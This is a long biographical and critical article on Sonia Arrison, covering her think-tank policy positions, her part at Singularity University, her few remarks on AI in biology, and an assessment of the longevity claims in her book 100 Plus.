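# Sonia Arrison: technology-policy analyst, author of 100 Plus and longevity investor

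## Education and work as a technology-policy analyst, 1994 to 2011

Sonia Arrison is a Canadian-born writer, technology-policy analyst and investor who works in California. Her best-known work is *100 Plus* (2011), a book about how careers, families and religion may change as people live longer. She was also an associate founder and trustee of Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation (not an accredited university) devoted to fast-improving technologies. It is named after the technological singularity, a supposed future point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Arrison also chairs a US group that lobbies for longevity research. Two measures are important to her writing on ageing, life expectancy (the average number of years a person would live if current death rates at each age stayed the same) and healthspan (the years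 of life spent in good health). Before most of this, she spent about a decade at a think tank, an organisation that publishes research and argument to influence public policy, where she covered broadband lines, junk e-mail and voting machines.

Arrison took a BA in political science and psychology, with a minor in economics, at the University of Calgary, and an MA in political science at the University of British Columbia, according to the Fraser Institute. The business directory Zonebourse dates the degrees to 1994 and 1995. Early in her career, she specialised in regulation and privatisation at the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank in Vancouver, and worked on regulatory and political questions between Canada and the United States at the Donner Canadian Foundation, a grant-making charity. She moved to the Pacific Research Institute (PRI) in 1999, according to the site World Transformed,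 which has the fullest biography of her for these years.

PRI is a free-market think tank in California. Antony Fisher, a British philanthropist, and James North, a San Francisco businessman, founded it in 1979, according to the article *Pacific Research Institute* on Kris Yotam's wiki. PRI argues for private initiative and limited government in health care, schools, the environment and technology. Its revenue was $4.8 million in 2012, according to SourceWatch's *Pacific Research Institute*.

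According to the yearly figures in *Pacific Research Institute (PRI)*, by the climate-campaign site DeSmog, foundations linked to the Koch family gave PRI about $1.17 million between 1999 and 2011. That is roughly two percent of what PRI would have spent in that time at its usual $5 million a year. The Scaife foundations gave more, about $4.5 million in all. The corporate donors include SBC (later AT&T), Verizon and Microsoft, which is awkward for a telecommunications analyst like Arrison. DeSmog took the corporate list from SourceWatch and gives no amounts for those three companies, so readers can't tell from it how much telephone-company money supported her work. She was already working on regulation and privatisation in Vancouver before she joined PRI.

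At PRI Arrison first ran the Center for Freedom and Technology, later became director of technology studies, and by 2007 was a senior fellow. She wrote, co-wrote or edited at least ten studies. Several were about California, including one on internet taxes, one on regulatory mistakes in the state's telephone policy, and *Punishing Innovation*, on how its legislators voted on technology bills. She also wrote a column for the news site TechNewsWorld, posted at the Technology Liberation Front, a group blog on technology policy, and hosted a radio programme called "digital dialogue" on the Voice America network. She gave evidence to the congressional Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce and to a California commission on political activity online, and taught at California's Command College, a training programme for police leaders. Her blog posts are chattier and more combative than the studies.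 Her interests also shift in them, and in 2006 she told readers she had spent the summer in New York on a book about the politics of longevity.

### Consumer privacy

In December 1999 Arrison published "Uncle Snoopy" in the San Diego Union-Tribune, opposing laws on what companies could do with customers' personal information. According to extracts in the University of Vermont's *Disadvantages*, a collection of quotations for debaters, she argued that direct marketing accounted for an estimated $184 billion in sales and 1.6 million jobs in California, that companies were already adopting their own privacy policies, and that government intrusion was "more troubling than the problem itself". Those figures cover all direct marketing, only part of which a privacy rule would affect, so they don't show the cost of any particular law.

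Her fuller treatment, *Consumer Privacy: A Free Choice Approach*, came out in Washington on 5 September 2001. The press notice, which the journalist McCullagh (2001) circulated as *PRI event 9/5 in DC*, listed her remedies as self-regulation, contract law, and more than a dozen technologies that people could use to protect themselves. On this view, a company's privacy policy is a promise that customers can hold it to, and those who want more protection can install it. Federal rules, also on this view, would slow innovation and would restrict speech by limiting what companies may say about their customers.

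Privacy advocates criticized the accounting. *Privacy, Consumers, and Costs*, hosted by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects that industry studies ignored the business companies lose when worried customers stay away, and that they defined "consumer benefits" so broadly that they included the sale of people's information without their consent, which most people would refuse if asked. The second objection challenges the basis of Arrison's argument, because a free choice approach depends on people knowing that they are choosing.

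For years federal policy stayed close to what she wanted, and Congress passed none of the general privacy bills then before it. But in 2018 California passed its Consumer Privacy Act, whose legislators had evidently concluded that self-regulation and contract were not enough. The law, in force from 2020, lets residents see what a business has collected about them, have it deleted, and refuse its sale. Voters strengthened it in November 2020. Her forecast of damage is harder to judge, because the state's technology companies kept growing but nobody can know how they would have done without the law.

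### Spam

Arrison's work on junk e-mail has held up better, at least in its diagnosis. Sending a million messages costs a spammer almost nothing, but internet providers have to pay to handle them and recipients spend time deleting them. Congress responded with the CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in January 2004. The act allowed marketers to send unsolicited commercial e-mail if they followed certain rules, such as offering a way to opt out (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

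In *Canning Spam*, Arrison proposed charging senders instead. They would buy electronic stamps from internet providers or a separate website, and filters would let stamped mail through, so that fewer genuine messages went to the junk folder. Ideally, according to SC Magazine's *Email stamps could nix spam*, each recipient would set the price for reaching their own inbox. A spammer who needs a million deliveries to make a handful of sales can't afford even a small fee on each.

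Early evidence supported her doubts about the law. At a 2004 hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 108-1024*, Senator John McCain put spam at 64 to 83 percent of all e-mail, up from 45 percent a year before. The Congressional Research Service also cited a filtering company, MX Logic, which found that 97 percent of spam in 2004 broke the new law. But the software developer Templeton, explaining how a stamp system might work, said it was complex and would take time to introduce. Senders, recipients and mail providers would all have to change their habits at roughly the same time.

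A commercial version appeared in 2006, when AOL let approved senders pay a company called Goodmail a small fee per message to bypass AOL's spam filters and have their mail marked as authentic. After a California Senate committee began asking questions about the service, Arrison defended it in *Spamalot Revisited*. Her opponents, including the United Farm Workers and MoveOn.org, warned of a "two-tiered Internet" in which rich senders bought delivery. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made a stronger version of this argument. It said that once AOL earned money on paid mail, it would have less reason to maintain its free list of trusted senders, and small charities would be blocked. That objection applies much more strongly to Goodmail than to Arrison's own scheme, in which the recipient sets the price.

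*Goodmail, One Year Later* (Seltzer, 2007) found no sign of the predicted harm and little sign that Goodmail was being used. The company counted about 300 brands as customers, but the American Red Cross, which it listed among its users, told Seltzer that it had not yet started. Goodmail closed in 2011. Better filtering by the big mail providers made spam bearable for most people. This market remedy fits Arrison's general outlook, but it worked without the price she had thought necessary.

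### Electronic voting

After the punch-card fiasco in Florida in 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which provided almost $4 billion for new equipment. Many counties bought touch-screen machines that stored votes electronically and, in many cases, printed nothing a voter could check, and computer scientists objected. In June 2005 Arrison (2005), in *E-voting is a good solution to Election Day voting woes*, announced a PRI study with her colleague Vince Vasquez, *Upgrading America's Ballot Box*, and dismissed talk of rigged elections as rumour fed by the internet. *Upgrading America's Ballot Box* proposed routine examination of the code to address software faults. It relied on a PRI poll in which 51 percent of Americans said they trusted the machines, and described this as strong approval.

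Vasquez later argued against paper voting records in a column that the political blogger Fleischman reprinted in *In case you need a reason to vote for Bruce McPherson today*. Vasquez wrote that printers jam, that printed records discriminate against disabled voters, and that hand counts are also open to fraud and error. Vasquez wanted better-trained poll workers, citizen voting councils and competitive bidding among suppliers, and urged voters to be wary of Debra Bowen, who was running for California secretary of state on a promise of stricter rules for voting machines.

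One example from the study shows the problem with this. In 2003 machines in Boone County, Indiana, recorded 144,000 votes in a county with fewer than 19,000 voters. A reader who commented on Arrison's post the same day pointed out that officials caught the error because it was absurdly large. An error of two hundred votes would have looked plausible. *Moving to Evidence-Based Elections* makes the general point that bugs or malicious code can alter an outcome undetectably, however carefully engineers design the system. Paper does fail, as Vasquez argued, but it fails independently of the software. Officials can count a sample of ballots by hand and compare the result with the machine's, and a fault in either count is then likely to show.

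Events went against Arrison and Vasquez more clearly on this issue than on any other. Bowen won in 2006, ordered a security review of the state's machines the next year, and limited the use of most touch-screen models. Other states moved back to paper over the following decade, and by 2020 more than nine in ten American votes had a paper record. *The Right to Vote Securely*, in the University of Colorado's law review, concludes that the paperless machines were generally less secure than the equipment they had replaced.

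### City networks

Arrison (2007) announced another PRI study, *Wi-Fi Waste*, in *Proof that Municipal Telecom Networks Are Financial Disasters* in February 2007. She wrote the study with Vasquez and Ronald Rizzuto, and it examined 52 city-run networks that competed in cable television, broadband and telephone service. According to the Reason Foundation's *The Muni Broadband Hall of Shame*, its main findings were that the networks used $840 million of local taxpayers' money over twenty years and failed to pay their way 77 percent of the time. Many relied on loans and transfers from the city's electricity or water utility. Arrison concluded that cities should not build new Wi-Fi systems.

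Ten of the 52 networks accounted for 78 percent of the losses. Dalton, Georgia, alone lost $171 million, or $5,320 per resident, while the other 42 networks lost an average of only about $4.4 million each. The study's title also doesn't match its sample, which consisted of networks that cities ran themselves. In most of the wireless plans then in the news, a private company would build the system at its own expense.

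San Francisco, PRI's home city, had a plan of that kind. The Mayor's Office announced it in January 2007 in *Mayor Newsom Announces First of Its Kind Wireless Initiative*. EarthLink, an internet provider, would cover the city, and Google would supply a free tier. The city offered access to its rights of way and expected to pay little or nothing. By late August EarthLink had withdrawn its offer to bear the cost, and in September a committee of the Board of Supervisors let the contract die. RCR Wireless's *SF kills Wi-Fi plans* (2007) put the cost at $14 million to $17 million. The citywide network was never built, according to IDG News Service's *San Francisco gives its main street free Wi-Fi, eyes citywide service*. Free service on Market Street came at the end of 2013.

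Arrison was right that the boom would end badly, but not for the reason her study gave. In *Some Governments Fail to Learn from Muni Wi-fi Failures*, her PRI colleague Daniel Ballon told Flowers that EarthLink and other private companies had "overestimated the technology, misjudged demand, and underestimated the costs". Ballon also blamed restrictive agreements with city governments that had stopped the companies from changing course. Even so, the main error was commercial, and unlike Dalton's taxpayers, San Francisco's did not have to cover the losses.

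Supporters of public networks also argue that cash flow is the wrong test for something a town builds because private companies serve it badly. More than 450 community networks now serve close to 800 American communities, according to Community Networks' *'Innovation' Think Tank Pushes Lazy Smear Of Community Broadband*, which cites Fairlawn, Ohio, where gigabit fibre can cost as little as $55 a month. The site promotes community broadband, and its count doesn't show how many networks break even. Still, the count is hard to reconcile with the view that such networks are generally disasters.

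Arrison objected to cities picking one or two suppliers and shutting out the rest, a narrower position than her headlines suggested. In a Technology Liberation Front post, archived there under *Articles by Sonia Arrison*, she praised Anaheim, which had a large municipal Wi-Fi network, for inviting every major mobile-phone company to cover the city.

### Open access and net neutrality

Around 2000 the main broadband dispute in the United States was over "open access", a rule that would have made cable companies carry rival internet providers on their lines. Arrison edited *Telecrisis: How Regulation Stifles High Speed Internet Access*, a PRI volume whose title states her position. People who hold that position usually argue that a company has less reason to build an expensive line if it must share it with competitors. In June 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Brand X, a small Californian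 provider that wanted such access, and upheld the regulators' decision to exempt cable broadband from the duties of a telephone company. Arrison called the ruling good for consumers and hoped it would begin wider reform.

The debate then moved from rival providers to websites, and to net neutrality, the principle that a network company should not block, slow or favour lawful content. Arrison saw no case for making it law. She wrote that network companies wanted to charge high-traffic sites more, and that it was unclear why this would be wrong. If they could not recover the cost of heavy use, the network would slow down for everyone, including the internet-telephone and video companies asking for protection. She thought the campaign was a quarrel over prices, with Google and eBay frightening the public to improve their bargaining position. In a 2006 column, she praised a federal official,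 most likely Federal Trade Commission chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, for urging caution. Majoras had questioned whether regulation should be the starting point in a speech the FTC published.

Civil-liberties groups told the history differently. For decades, federal rules had barred telephone companies from discriminating against services that used their lines. In *Restoring Long-Standing Net Neutrality Protections*, the ACLU credits those rules with making it possible for independent internet providers and equipment makers to start up. The protections ended in 2005 with the change that Arrison welcomed. This is a serious problem for her argument, because the open internet she credited to the market had grown on regulated telephone lines.

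Techdirt's 2006 post *Note To Telcos* attacked her more rudely, although it shared her view that legislation was premature. It called her a shill for the telephone companies that funded PRI but gave no figures for the funding. Its better point was that Arrison was inconsistent, because she accused Google of scare tactics shortly after writing that a neutrality law would mean the end of the internet as people knew it. It also noted that the heads of the telephone companies had openly said they wanted Google to pay extra to reach their subscribers, which she treated as a scare.

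The disasters that each side predicted did not happen. The Federal Communications Commission adopted strong net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and voted to restore them in 2024. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, but California kept its own neutrality law. In *The Once and Future "Net Neutrality"*, a later PRI post, Cleland argues that the network's performance during the pandemic, when traffic soared, shows that it did not need federal rules. That is partly fair, but the network also kept working between 2015 and 2017, when the rules banned the paid priority that Arrison had defended.

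### Her general view of regulation

All these positions rest on the expectation that companies and their customers will usually correct a technology's problems sooner and better than an early law would. Arrison also tended to look for a competitor behind any call for regulation, whether it was Google on net neutrality or McAfee complaining about Microsoft's security features. When Microsoft and its old rival Novell agreed in 2006 to make their software work together, she called it "proof that the marketplace can deliver benefits to consumers without government help". One deal is weak evidence for that claim, and the antitrust cases Microsoft had already faced on two continents may have made it more willing to cooperate.

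Electronic voting does not fit this outlook well. Governments were the only buyers, federal money led them to buy quickly, and voters who distrusted a machine could not choose a different one. Competition among suppliers could lower prices without giving anyone a reason to make the count checkable.

Arrison noticed the other exception herself. Google launched Street View in 2007, with photographs that showed sunbathers at Stanford and a man urinating in San Bruno. She wrote that the service raised "concerns that need to be addressed" even if it broke no privacy law. Google argued that any passer-by could have seen the same things, but she rejected that defence because a picture on the web lasts longer than a passer-by's glimpse. Her remedies of 2001 offered little help, since the people in the photographs had no contract with Google and no software that could have kept them out of the pictures.

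## Singularity University and her statements on AI, from 2008

Arrison was still a senior fellow at PRI when she helped start Singularity University in 2008. The school took its name and much of its outlook from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had plotted the speed and memory of computer chips and found that they improved exponentially. He expected medicine and energy to start improving at the same pace, and machines to eventually surpass human intelligence and merge with it.

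Peter Diamandis, a physician who ran the X Prize Foundation and promoted private spaceflight, read the book and proposed a school to Kurzweil over dinner, according to Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?*. A founders' conference followed on 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, which later leased the school its premises. NASA (2009) at first listed its centre director, Pete Worden, among the founders, along with Kurzweil, Diamandis, and Robert Richards and Michael Simpson of the International Space University. It then issued a correction stating that Worden had hosted the conference and offered advice, but that no NASA employee helped to run the school or had a financial interest in it. The school now names only Diamandis and Kurzweil as founders.

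### What it taught and who paid

*Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (Pae, 2009) described a plan to bring graduate students together for nine weeks. They would learn about each other's disciplines and then look for ways to reduce poverty, hunger and pandemics. The ten fields of study included biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI, space, energy, law and finance. Each team had to design something that could improve the lives of a billion people within ten years.

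The first course began in June 2009 with 40 students from 13 countries, chosen from more than 1,200 applicants, according to the school's press release, *Singularity University Launches Inaugural Summer Program at Moffett Field* (SpaceRef, 2009). Each student was a specialist in one of the ten fields. Seven were in policy, law and ethics, the largest group and the one closest to Arrison's work. Only three were in AI and robotics, although the school was named after an event in machine intelligence.

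Fees and gifts funded Singularity University. By 2010 the summer course had grown to ten weeks and 80 places at $25,000 each, and a nine-day course for executives cost $15,000, according to Vance's New York Times article *Merely Human?*. At full price, the summer course would have brought in $2 million. Google had given more than $250,000, and several of its earliest employees had each personally given $100,000. The venture-capital firm ePlanet gave $250,000, which made it a "corporate founder", and one of its partners joined the board of trustees. Later corporate founders included Cisco, Genentech, Nokia and Autodesk, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

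### Her title and her years as a trustee

Arrison was an "associate founder" of Singularity University. Her publisher's page, Hachette Book Group's *Sonia Arrison*, calls her "a founder", as did the New York Times, but that overstates her part. The best evidence comes from Diamandis, who had no reason to get it wrong. In HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), he wrote that he and Kurzweil had started the school with the support of a dozen "Associate Founders", and he included Arrison in his list of them. Lifeboat Foundation's *Singularity University* (2009), an announcement from February of that year, gives her the same title and also counts her among the faculty and advisers. The school's present account of its founding does not mention associate founders.

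Associate founders were early backers who, in NASA's words, "contributed time and capital". Keith Kleiner, a former Google employee who is also on Diamandis's list, gave $100,000. Vance gives no figure for Arrison.

*Sonia Arrison*, a profile in the business directory The Org, lists her as also having been a trustee for nine years, but does not give the dates. A podcast host introduced her as a trustee in October 2011. The school did not exist before September 2008, so her nine years must have ended between late 2017 and late 2020. That fits a Fraser Institute biography, which still lists her as a trustee while she was editing the online magazine The Bold Italic.

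The Org lists her as an adviser to Singularity University since then but gives no dates. The World Stem Cell Summit's biography, *Sonia Arrison*, lists the school among the things she did "previously", so she may no longer be an adviser.

### The school's purpose and its critics

In 2010, Arrison told Vance that she expected people to wake up one day and find that doctors could regenerate a liver. "It will happen so fast," she said, "and the role of Singularity University is to prepare people in advance." She described *100 Plus*, the book she was then writing, as part of the same effort. Her example came from medicine, although the singularity is usually an idea about machines. The remark is consistent with her decade at PRI, because a school can prepare people for a new technology without new legislation.

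Arrison was as confident as the school's leaders that change was coming, but she later became more cautious than they were about predicting when. Diamandis told students in 2010 that he aimed to live for 700 years. More than a decade later, Arrison called talk of living to 500 "wildly aspirational" and said that predicting dates for breakthroughs was dangerous and unhelpful. She still thought a very big breakthrough was inevitable at some point, though that claim is hard to test without a date.

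Vance's article also quoted several sceptics. Andrew Orlowski, a British journalist, said the singularity was "rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship". William Bainbridge, who had spent two decades assessing grant proposals for the US National Science Foundation, said that exponential gains in computing power were not producing exponential results. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a naval weapons centre, had found that the number of important innovations per head of world population peaked in 1873. He doubted that the kind of AI Kurzweil described would ever appear.

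Huebner's doubt about AI has held up poorly, while Bainbridge's objection has held up better, at least in medicine. A faster computer can propose more drugs, but clinical trials still take time to show how patients respond. This matters for Arrison's liver, since a treatment that must go through years of trials is unlikely to surprise anyone overnight.

Vance also noticed that most of the executives on the spring course were less interested in living forever than in their next business venture. One of them, an investor who thought the $15,000 was well spent, was considering ventures with his classmates. This ordinary motive makes the school seem less strange than its name suggests, and less ambitious.

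The school's chief executive replied the same weekend in *The New York Times explained* (Ismail, 2010). He accepted that the article was accurate but complained that it was too narrow. He wrote that the school centred on its summer course, where students would begin with clean water, home energy, food and consumer waste, and spend the second half on team projects. He said the curriculum gave significant time to the risks of new technologies. He also argued that even someone who thought the predicted changes unlikely should want a place to study them, because their effects would be so large.

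That last argument is a good reason to study the singularity, but not to expect it or be cheerful about it. Ismail also didn't answer Orlowski, because teaching people to work on clean water may well help the poor but doesn't determine who would get a life-extending treatment first.

Later criticism was about the organisation's conduct. It began as a non-profit and became a for-profit company in 2012 and 2013, while Arrison was a trustee. In February 2018 Sarah McBride reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that Google had ended a grant worth $1.5 million a year. She also reported allegations of discrimination and an allegation that a teacher had sexually harassed a student. Faculty members complained about the focus on profit. The company still announced a $32 million funding round that year. In 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that COVID-19 had spread among attendees at a mostly maskless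 event led by Diamandis and held in breach of a local stay-at-home order.

The company moved from the NASA site to Santa Clara, California, in 2019. It now sells executive courses and consulting, supports start-ups, and runs conferences in several countries.

### The Singularity Summit

In October 2011, Arrison also spoke about longevity at the Singularity Summit in New York. The summit, which people often confuse with the school, was a yearly conference that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research non-profit, had run since 2006. Kurzweil had also helped start the summit, with the investor Peter Thiel and the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

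Singularity University treated AI as one of ten useful fields, with risks that students should know about. The Singularity Institute worked mainly on the risk that a machine more intelligent than people might pursue goals that harm them. It wanted researchers to solve that problem before anyone built such a machine. The Summit's programme went beyond this risk, which is why it included a talk on longer lives.

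Arrison spoke at the Singularity Summit when the Singularity Institute ran it. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit and its own name to Singularity University, and the next month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Singularity University's company has since held its own conferences under the Summit name, including one in Madrid in 2024.

### What she has said about AI

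Arrison has made few recorded remarks on AI, and nearly all of them are about biology. In an October 2011 interview with Sander Olson, she suggested that AI could help to reverse-engineer human biology. Reverse-engineering means taking something apart to learn how it works, usually without its plans. The human body has no available plans and far more interacting parts than a person can follow, so it was reasonable to expect AI to help.

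The same month, she recorded a podcast with Nikola Danaylov, who had met her at Singularity University. In *Sonia Arrison*, Danaylov (2011) lists their topics, including cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), the major religions, and her "take on the technological singularity and our chances of surviving it". His written summary doesn't include her view of those chances. The phrase about survival is his, so it doesn't show whether she was worried.

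She said most about AI more than ten years later, in *Sonia Arrison*, an interview with the longevity site Lifespan.io. Looking back over the decade since her book, she said that AI and biology companies used to be separate, but that almost every biology company now used AI. Asked what technology had contributed most to research on ageing, she said AI was probably the most important, and also mentioned 3D printing, large computing platforms and big data.

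A different kind of contribution, she said, was that more people had come to see biology as an engineering project rather than a black box that nobody could or should touch, and this was bringing new talent into the field. She had put the same idea to Olson in 2011, but now she presented it as a description of how researchers already thought.

The interviewer objected that AI turns biology into a black box again, because researchers put in data and get back results they can check but may have no idea how the system reached them. Arrison agreed, but said that in biology researchers create neither what goes in nor what comes out, whereas with AI "at least you code the thing that's going in", which gives them a little more control. She conceded that AI was "also kind of nebulous" and returned to the subject of the new talent.

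Her reply is weak. Programmers write the code that trains a modern AI system, but what the system learns is stored in millions or billions of numbers that the training process adjusts and that people find very hard to interpret. Controlling the code therefore gives researchers only limited insight into why a system recommends one molecule over another.

A better answer would have started from the interviewer's concession that researchers can verify the results. If a molecule works safely in a trial, doctors can use it before anyone understands how the AI found it, much as they used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The lack of explanation matters more when a drug fails, because nobody can easily tell what the system got wrong.

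By late 2026, events had largely confirmed her expectation that AI would become a serious tool in biology. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The drug gave encouraging results in an early trial in patients (Phase 2a), published in Nature Medicine in 2025. Scientists have also used AI to design proteins that bound to their intended targets in laboratory tests. Neither the drug nor the proteins are a treatment for ageing itself, and even the drug is probably years from approval.

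Arrison appears to have published nothing on AI safety, on how governments should regulate AI, or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. She has belonged to organisations that discuss such questions, including the Lifeboat Foundation, which is concerned with threats to human survival, and the Foresight Institute, where she is a board member, but membership doesn't reveal her own opinion. Her arguments against early internet regulation don't reliably indicate her views on AI either, because they concerned spam, broadband and customer data, and predate today's AI systems by years.

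## The book 100 Plus, its argument and its critics

Shortly after her 2006 summer in New York, while her book on the politics of longevity was still unfinished, Arrison wrote in a column that a new map of the mouse brain and other medical advances would soon force political leaders to face difficult policy questions. Later accounts give different origins for the book. L200's *Why this Best-Selling Author is Investing in Longevity* (2018) says she saw a longevity revolution coming while watching *The Swan*, a Fox television show that gave women cosmetic surgery and entered them in a beauty pageant. She had been curious about the subject since childhood, when her grandparents aged well and other people didn't. The Foresight Institute credits PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel with convincing her to turn her articles on longevity into a book.

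These accounts are compatible. *The Swan* ran in 2004 and 2005, shortly before the New York summer, and Thiel could have pressed her at any time before Basic Books published *100 Plus* in August 2011. Thiel, a longtime friend, also wrote the foreword, and his foundation gave away copies at the Singularity Summit that October. According to Nautilus' *The Immortality Hype* (2016), Arrison had introduced him to Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who thinks medicine could halt ageing and whose research foundation Thiel helped fund.

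In *Changing the Mythology*, Arrison (2011) quoted a reviewer who hoped that books like *100 Plus* would help turn engineered longevity from a "hard sell" into something obvious and accepted. She said this was precisely why she wrote the book.

### A life expectancy of 150

Arrison gives the fullest short statement of her argument in her Summit talk, *Coming Age of Longevity 100 Plus*. Then 39, she said that life expectancy might roughly double during her lifetime, to 150 healthy years. The publisher's description of *100 Plus* makes a much smaller claim, that the first person to live to 150 has probably already been born. One such person would be an extreme exception, since the oldest person on record died at 122, but an average of 150 would require death rates among the old to fall almost to zero.

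Two researchers had already bet on the smaller claim that someone alive in 2000 would reach 150. That year the biologist Steven Austad bet that it would happen, and S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing at the University of Illinois at Chicago, bet against it, with the winnings to be collected by the winner's heirs.

Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had risen by about 2.5 years per decade for two centuries, the demographer James Vaupel said in PRB's *More of Us on Track to Reach Age 100* (2011). At that pace, it would take 280 years to go from 80 to Arrison's figure of 150. She was therefore predicting a break with the trend, although she introduced her prediction with a chart showing life expectancy rising from 43 years in 1850 to nearly 80.

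Olshansky attributes most of the 20th-century gain in life expectancy to a fall in infant deaths, which cannot be repeated, and expected the rise to "hit a wall soon, if it hasn't already" (quoted in Bownds 2016). Arrison knew about the fall in infant deaths and replied that gains since about 1950 had come from people over 65. That is largely true of rich countries, but gains at those ages are harder to achieve. Olshansky and two colleagues calculated in 1990 that curing every cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because people saved from one disease of old age soon die of another. For people to live to 150, medicine would have to slow or repair ageing itself.

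US life expectancy has so far followed Olshansky's forecast more closely than Vaupel's. It was 78.7 years in 2011, fell to 76.4 in 2021 during the pandemic, and reached 79.0 in 2024, according to federal figures. At Vaupel's pace, it would have risen by more than three years over that period. Arrison blamed much of the American decline on the opioid epidemic and other social causes in the later Lifespan.io interview (*Sonia Arrison*). Those causes are real, but Utkus and Mitchell (2025) note that gains have also begun to slow in richer and older nations generally. In a 2024 study summarised by Slashdot, Olshansky predicted that at most 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men in the longest-lived places would reach 100 this century.

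Arrison responded that people have repeatedly outlived the limits demographers proposed. She had good evidence for this. In 2002 Vaupel and Jim Oeppen listed a series of supposed maximums that some population had exceeded, on average, five years after publication. But the failure of those limits doesn't make living to 150 likely, and Olshansky's 2024 forecast explicitly excludes any treatment that markedly slows ageing. The disagreement is about whether such a treatment will arrive, and mortality data can't settle that.

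### Organs, genes and worms

Arrison expected longer lives to come from gene therapy and regenerative medicine, which repairs or replaces tissues and organs. In HuffPost's *I'm Planning My 150th Birthday Party* (2011), she said doctors had already grown bladders and windpipes from patients' own stem cells and "successfully implanted" them.

The worst mistake in Arrison's argument concerns synthetic windpipes, though much of the press made it too. In Docksai's *The Futurist Interviews Longevity Expert Sonia Arrison*, she described a man with cancer of the windpipe who was cancer-free a month after receiving a new one on a synthetic scaffold. The details match Andemariam Beyene, whom the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini operated on in Stockholm in June 2011. Beyene died in January 2014, and two other patients who received synthetic windpipes from Macchiarini in Sweden also died. The Lancet retracted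 the paper on Beyene's operation in 2018, and in 2023 a Swedish appeals court sentenced Macchiarini to two and a half years in prison for gross assault against the three patients.

Arrison used the plural, so she probably also meant a 2008 operation in Barcelona, in which Macchiarini used a donor's windpipe stripped of its cells and reseeded with the patient's own. The patient survived but had serious complications, and The Lancet retracted the paper on that operation too, in 2023.

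Anthony Atala's team reported encouraging results with the bladders in seven young patients in 2006, but a later trial in ten children found no useful improvement and too many serious complications.

In 2011 Arrison also predicted that an engineered human heart was ten to twenty years away, which means between 2021 and 2031. Surgeons have since transplanted hearts from gene-edited pigs into a few patients, and researchers have begun testing patches of laboratory-grown heart muscle in people. No surgeon is known to have implanted a whole heart grown from a patient's own cells.

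Gene therapy has done better. In late 2011 Arrison blogged about a British trial that had treated six people with haemophilia B, and US regulators approved a gene therapy for the disease in 2022. However, that therapy corrects an inherited fault and does nothing about ageing.

Arrison relied on the biologist Cynthia Kenyon for evidence about ageing itself, saying that Kenyon's worms lived six times longer after "a couple of tweaks" to their genes. In Kenyon's famous result, a single mutation only doubled the worms' lifespan, to about six weeks, according to Nautilus. The sixfold figure fits a 2003 experiment in which Kenyon's team also removed the worms' reproductive tissue. The effect tends to shrink in more complicated animals. The drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice by 9 to 14 percent when treatment began at an age equivalent to about 60 in humans. National Geographic warns that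 results in worms and mice may not carry over to humans at all.

The Lifespan.io interviewer asked Arrison about setbacks with two approaches in her book, resveratrol (a compound in red wine) and senolytics (drugs that kill worn-out cells). She answered that every sector has failures, and compared them with PayPal's forgotten competitors. That comparison is too kind to longevity research, because some company was likely to succeed at electronic payment, which everyone knew was possible, while it is still unknown whether any drug can slow human ageing.

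By then she had stopped giving dates, but she thought success more likely because there were "more shots on goal". In one such attempt, in April 2026, an ophthalmologist injected ER-100, a treatment intended to make old cells behave like younger ones, into the eye of a man with advanced glaucoma (Max 2026, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*). The trial is for an eye disease, so it can't show whether anyone will live longer.

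### Would longer lives make people richer?

Arrison argued that health creates wealth as well as resulting from it. She told the Summit that the past century's gains in life expectancy were worth about $1.2 million "to the current population" and that gains from 1970 to 2000 had added $3.2 trillion to national wealth. Both numbers match those in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006) by the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, but she misstated them. The first is for each representative American and the second is per year, as she correctly told HuffPost.

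More importantly, both figures are estimates of what extra years of life are worth to people, not money anyone earned. Murphy and Topel valued those years by estimating what people would pay for a lower risk of death. The method is respectable, and Finance & Development's *Health, Wealth, and Welfare* (2004) recommends a similar measure, "full income", because GDP per head leaves out the value of a longer life. But the method measures how much people value longer lives, not whether longer lives make an economy more productive.

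Arrison used a different result for productivity. If two countries are otherwise alike but life expectancy is five years longer in one, that country's income per person grows 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points faster each year. The range most likely comes from a 2000 article by the economists David Bloom and David Canning. Compounded over 50 years, an extra 0.5 points a year would leave the healthier country's income per person about 28 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and an extra 0.3 points would leave it about 16 percent higher.

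"Imagine if it's a 20-year difference!" Arrison told Docksai. But the underlying studies compared countries between 1965 and 1990, when a five-year advantage in life expectancy often meant fewer infections among children and people of working age. They included no increase comparable to a rise in life expectancy from 80 to 150.

Even within their own range, the studies are open to dispute, since rich countries can buy better health. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson tried to avoid this problem by studying the new drugs and public-health campaigns of the 1940s, which quickly raised life expectancy in some poor countries from around 40 to over 60. They predicted each country's improvement from its initial diseases and the dates of the global campaigns, so its own economic success could not be the cause. They found no positive effect on GDP per head over 40 or 60 years. Population rose by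 about 1.5 percent for every 1 percent gain in life expectancy, while total output rose much less.

Bloom, Canning and Günther Fink replied that a country's health in 1940 also affected its later growth and should be included in the calculation. Bloom (2021) associates a 10 percent rise in life expectancy with 0.4 percentage points of extra annual growth over the longer run. Serious economists therefore supported Arrison's position, but she presented a contested finding as settled four years after Acemoglu and Johnson had published their contrary finding.

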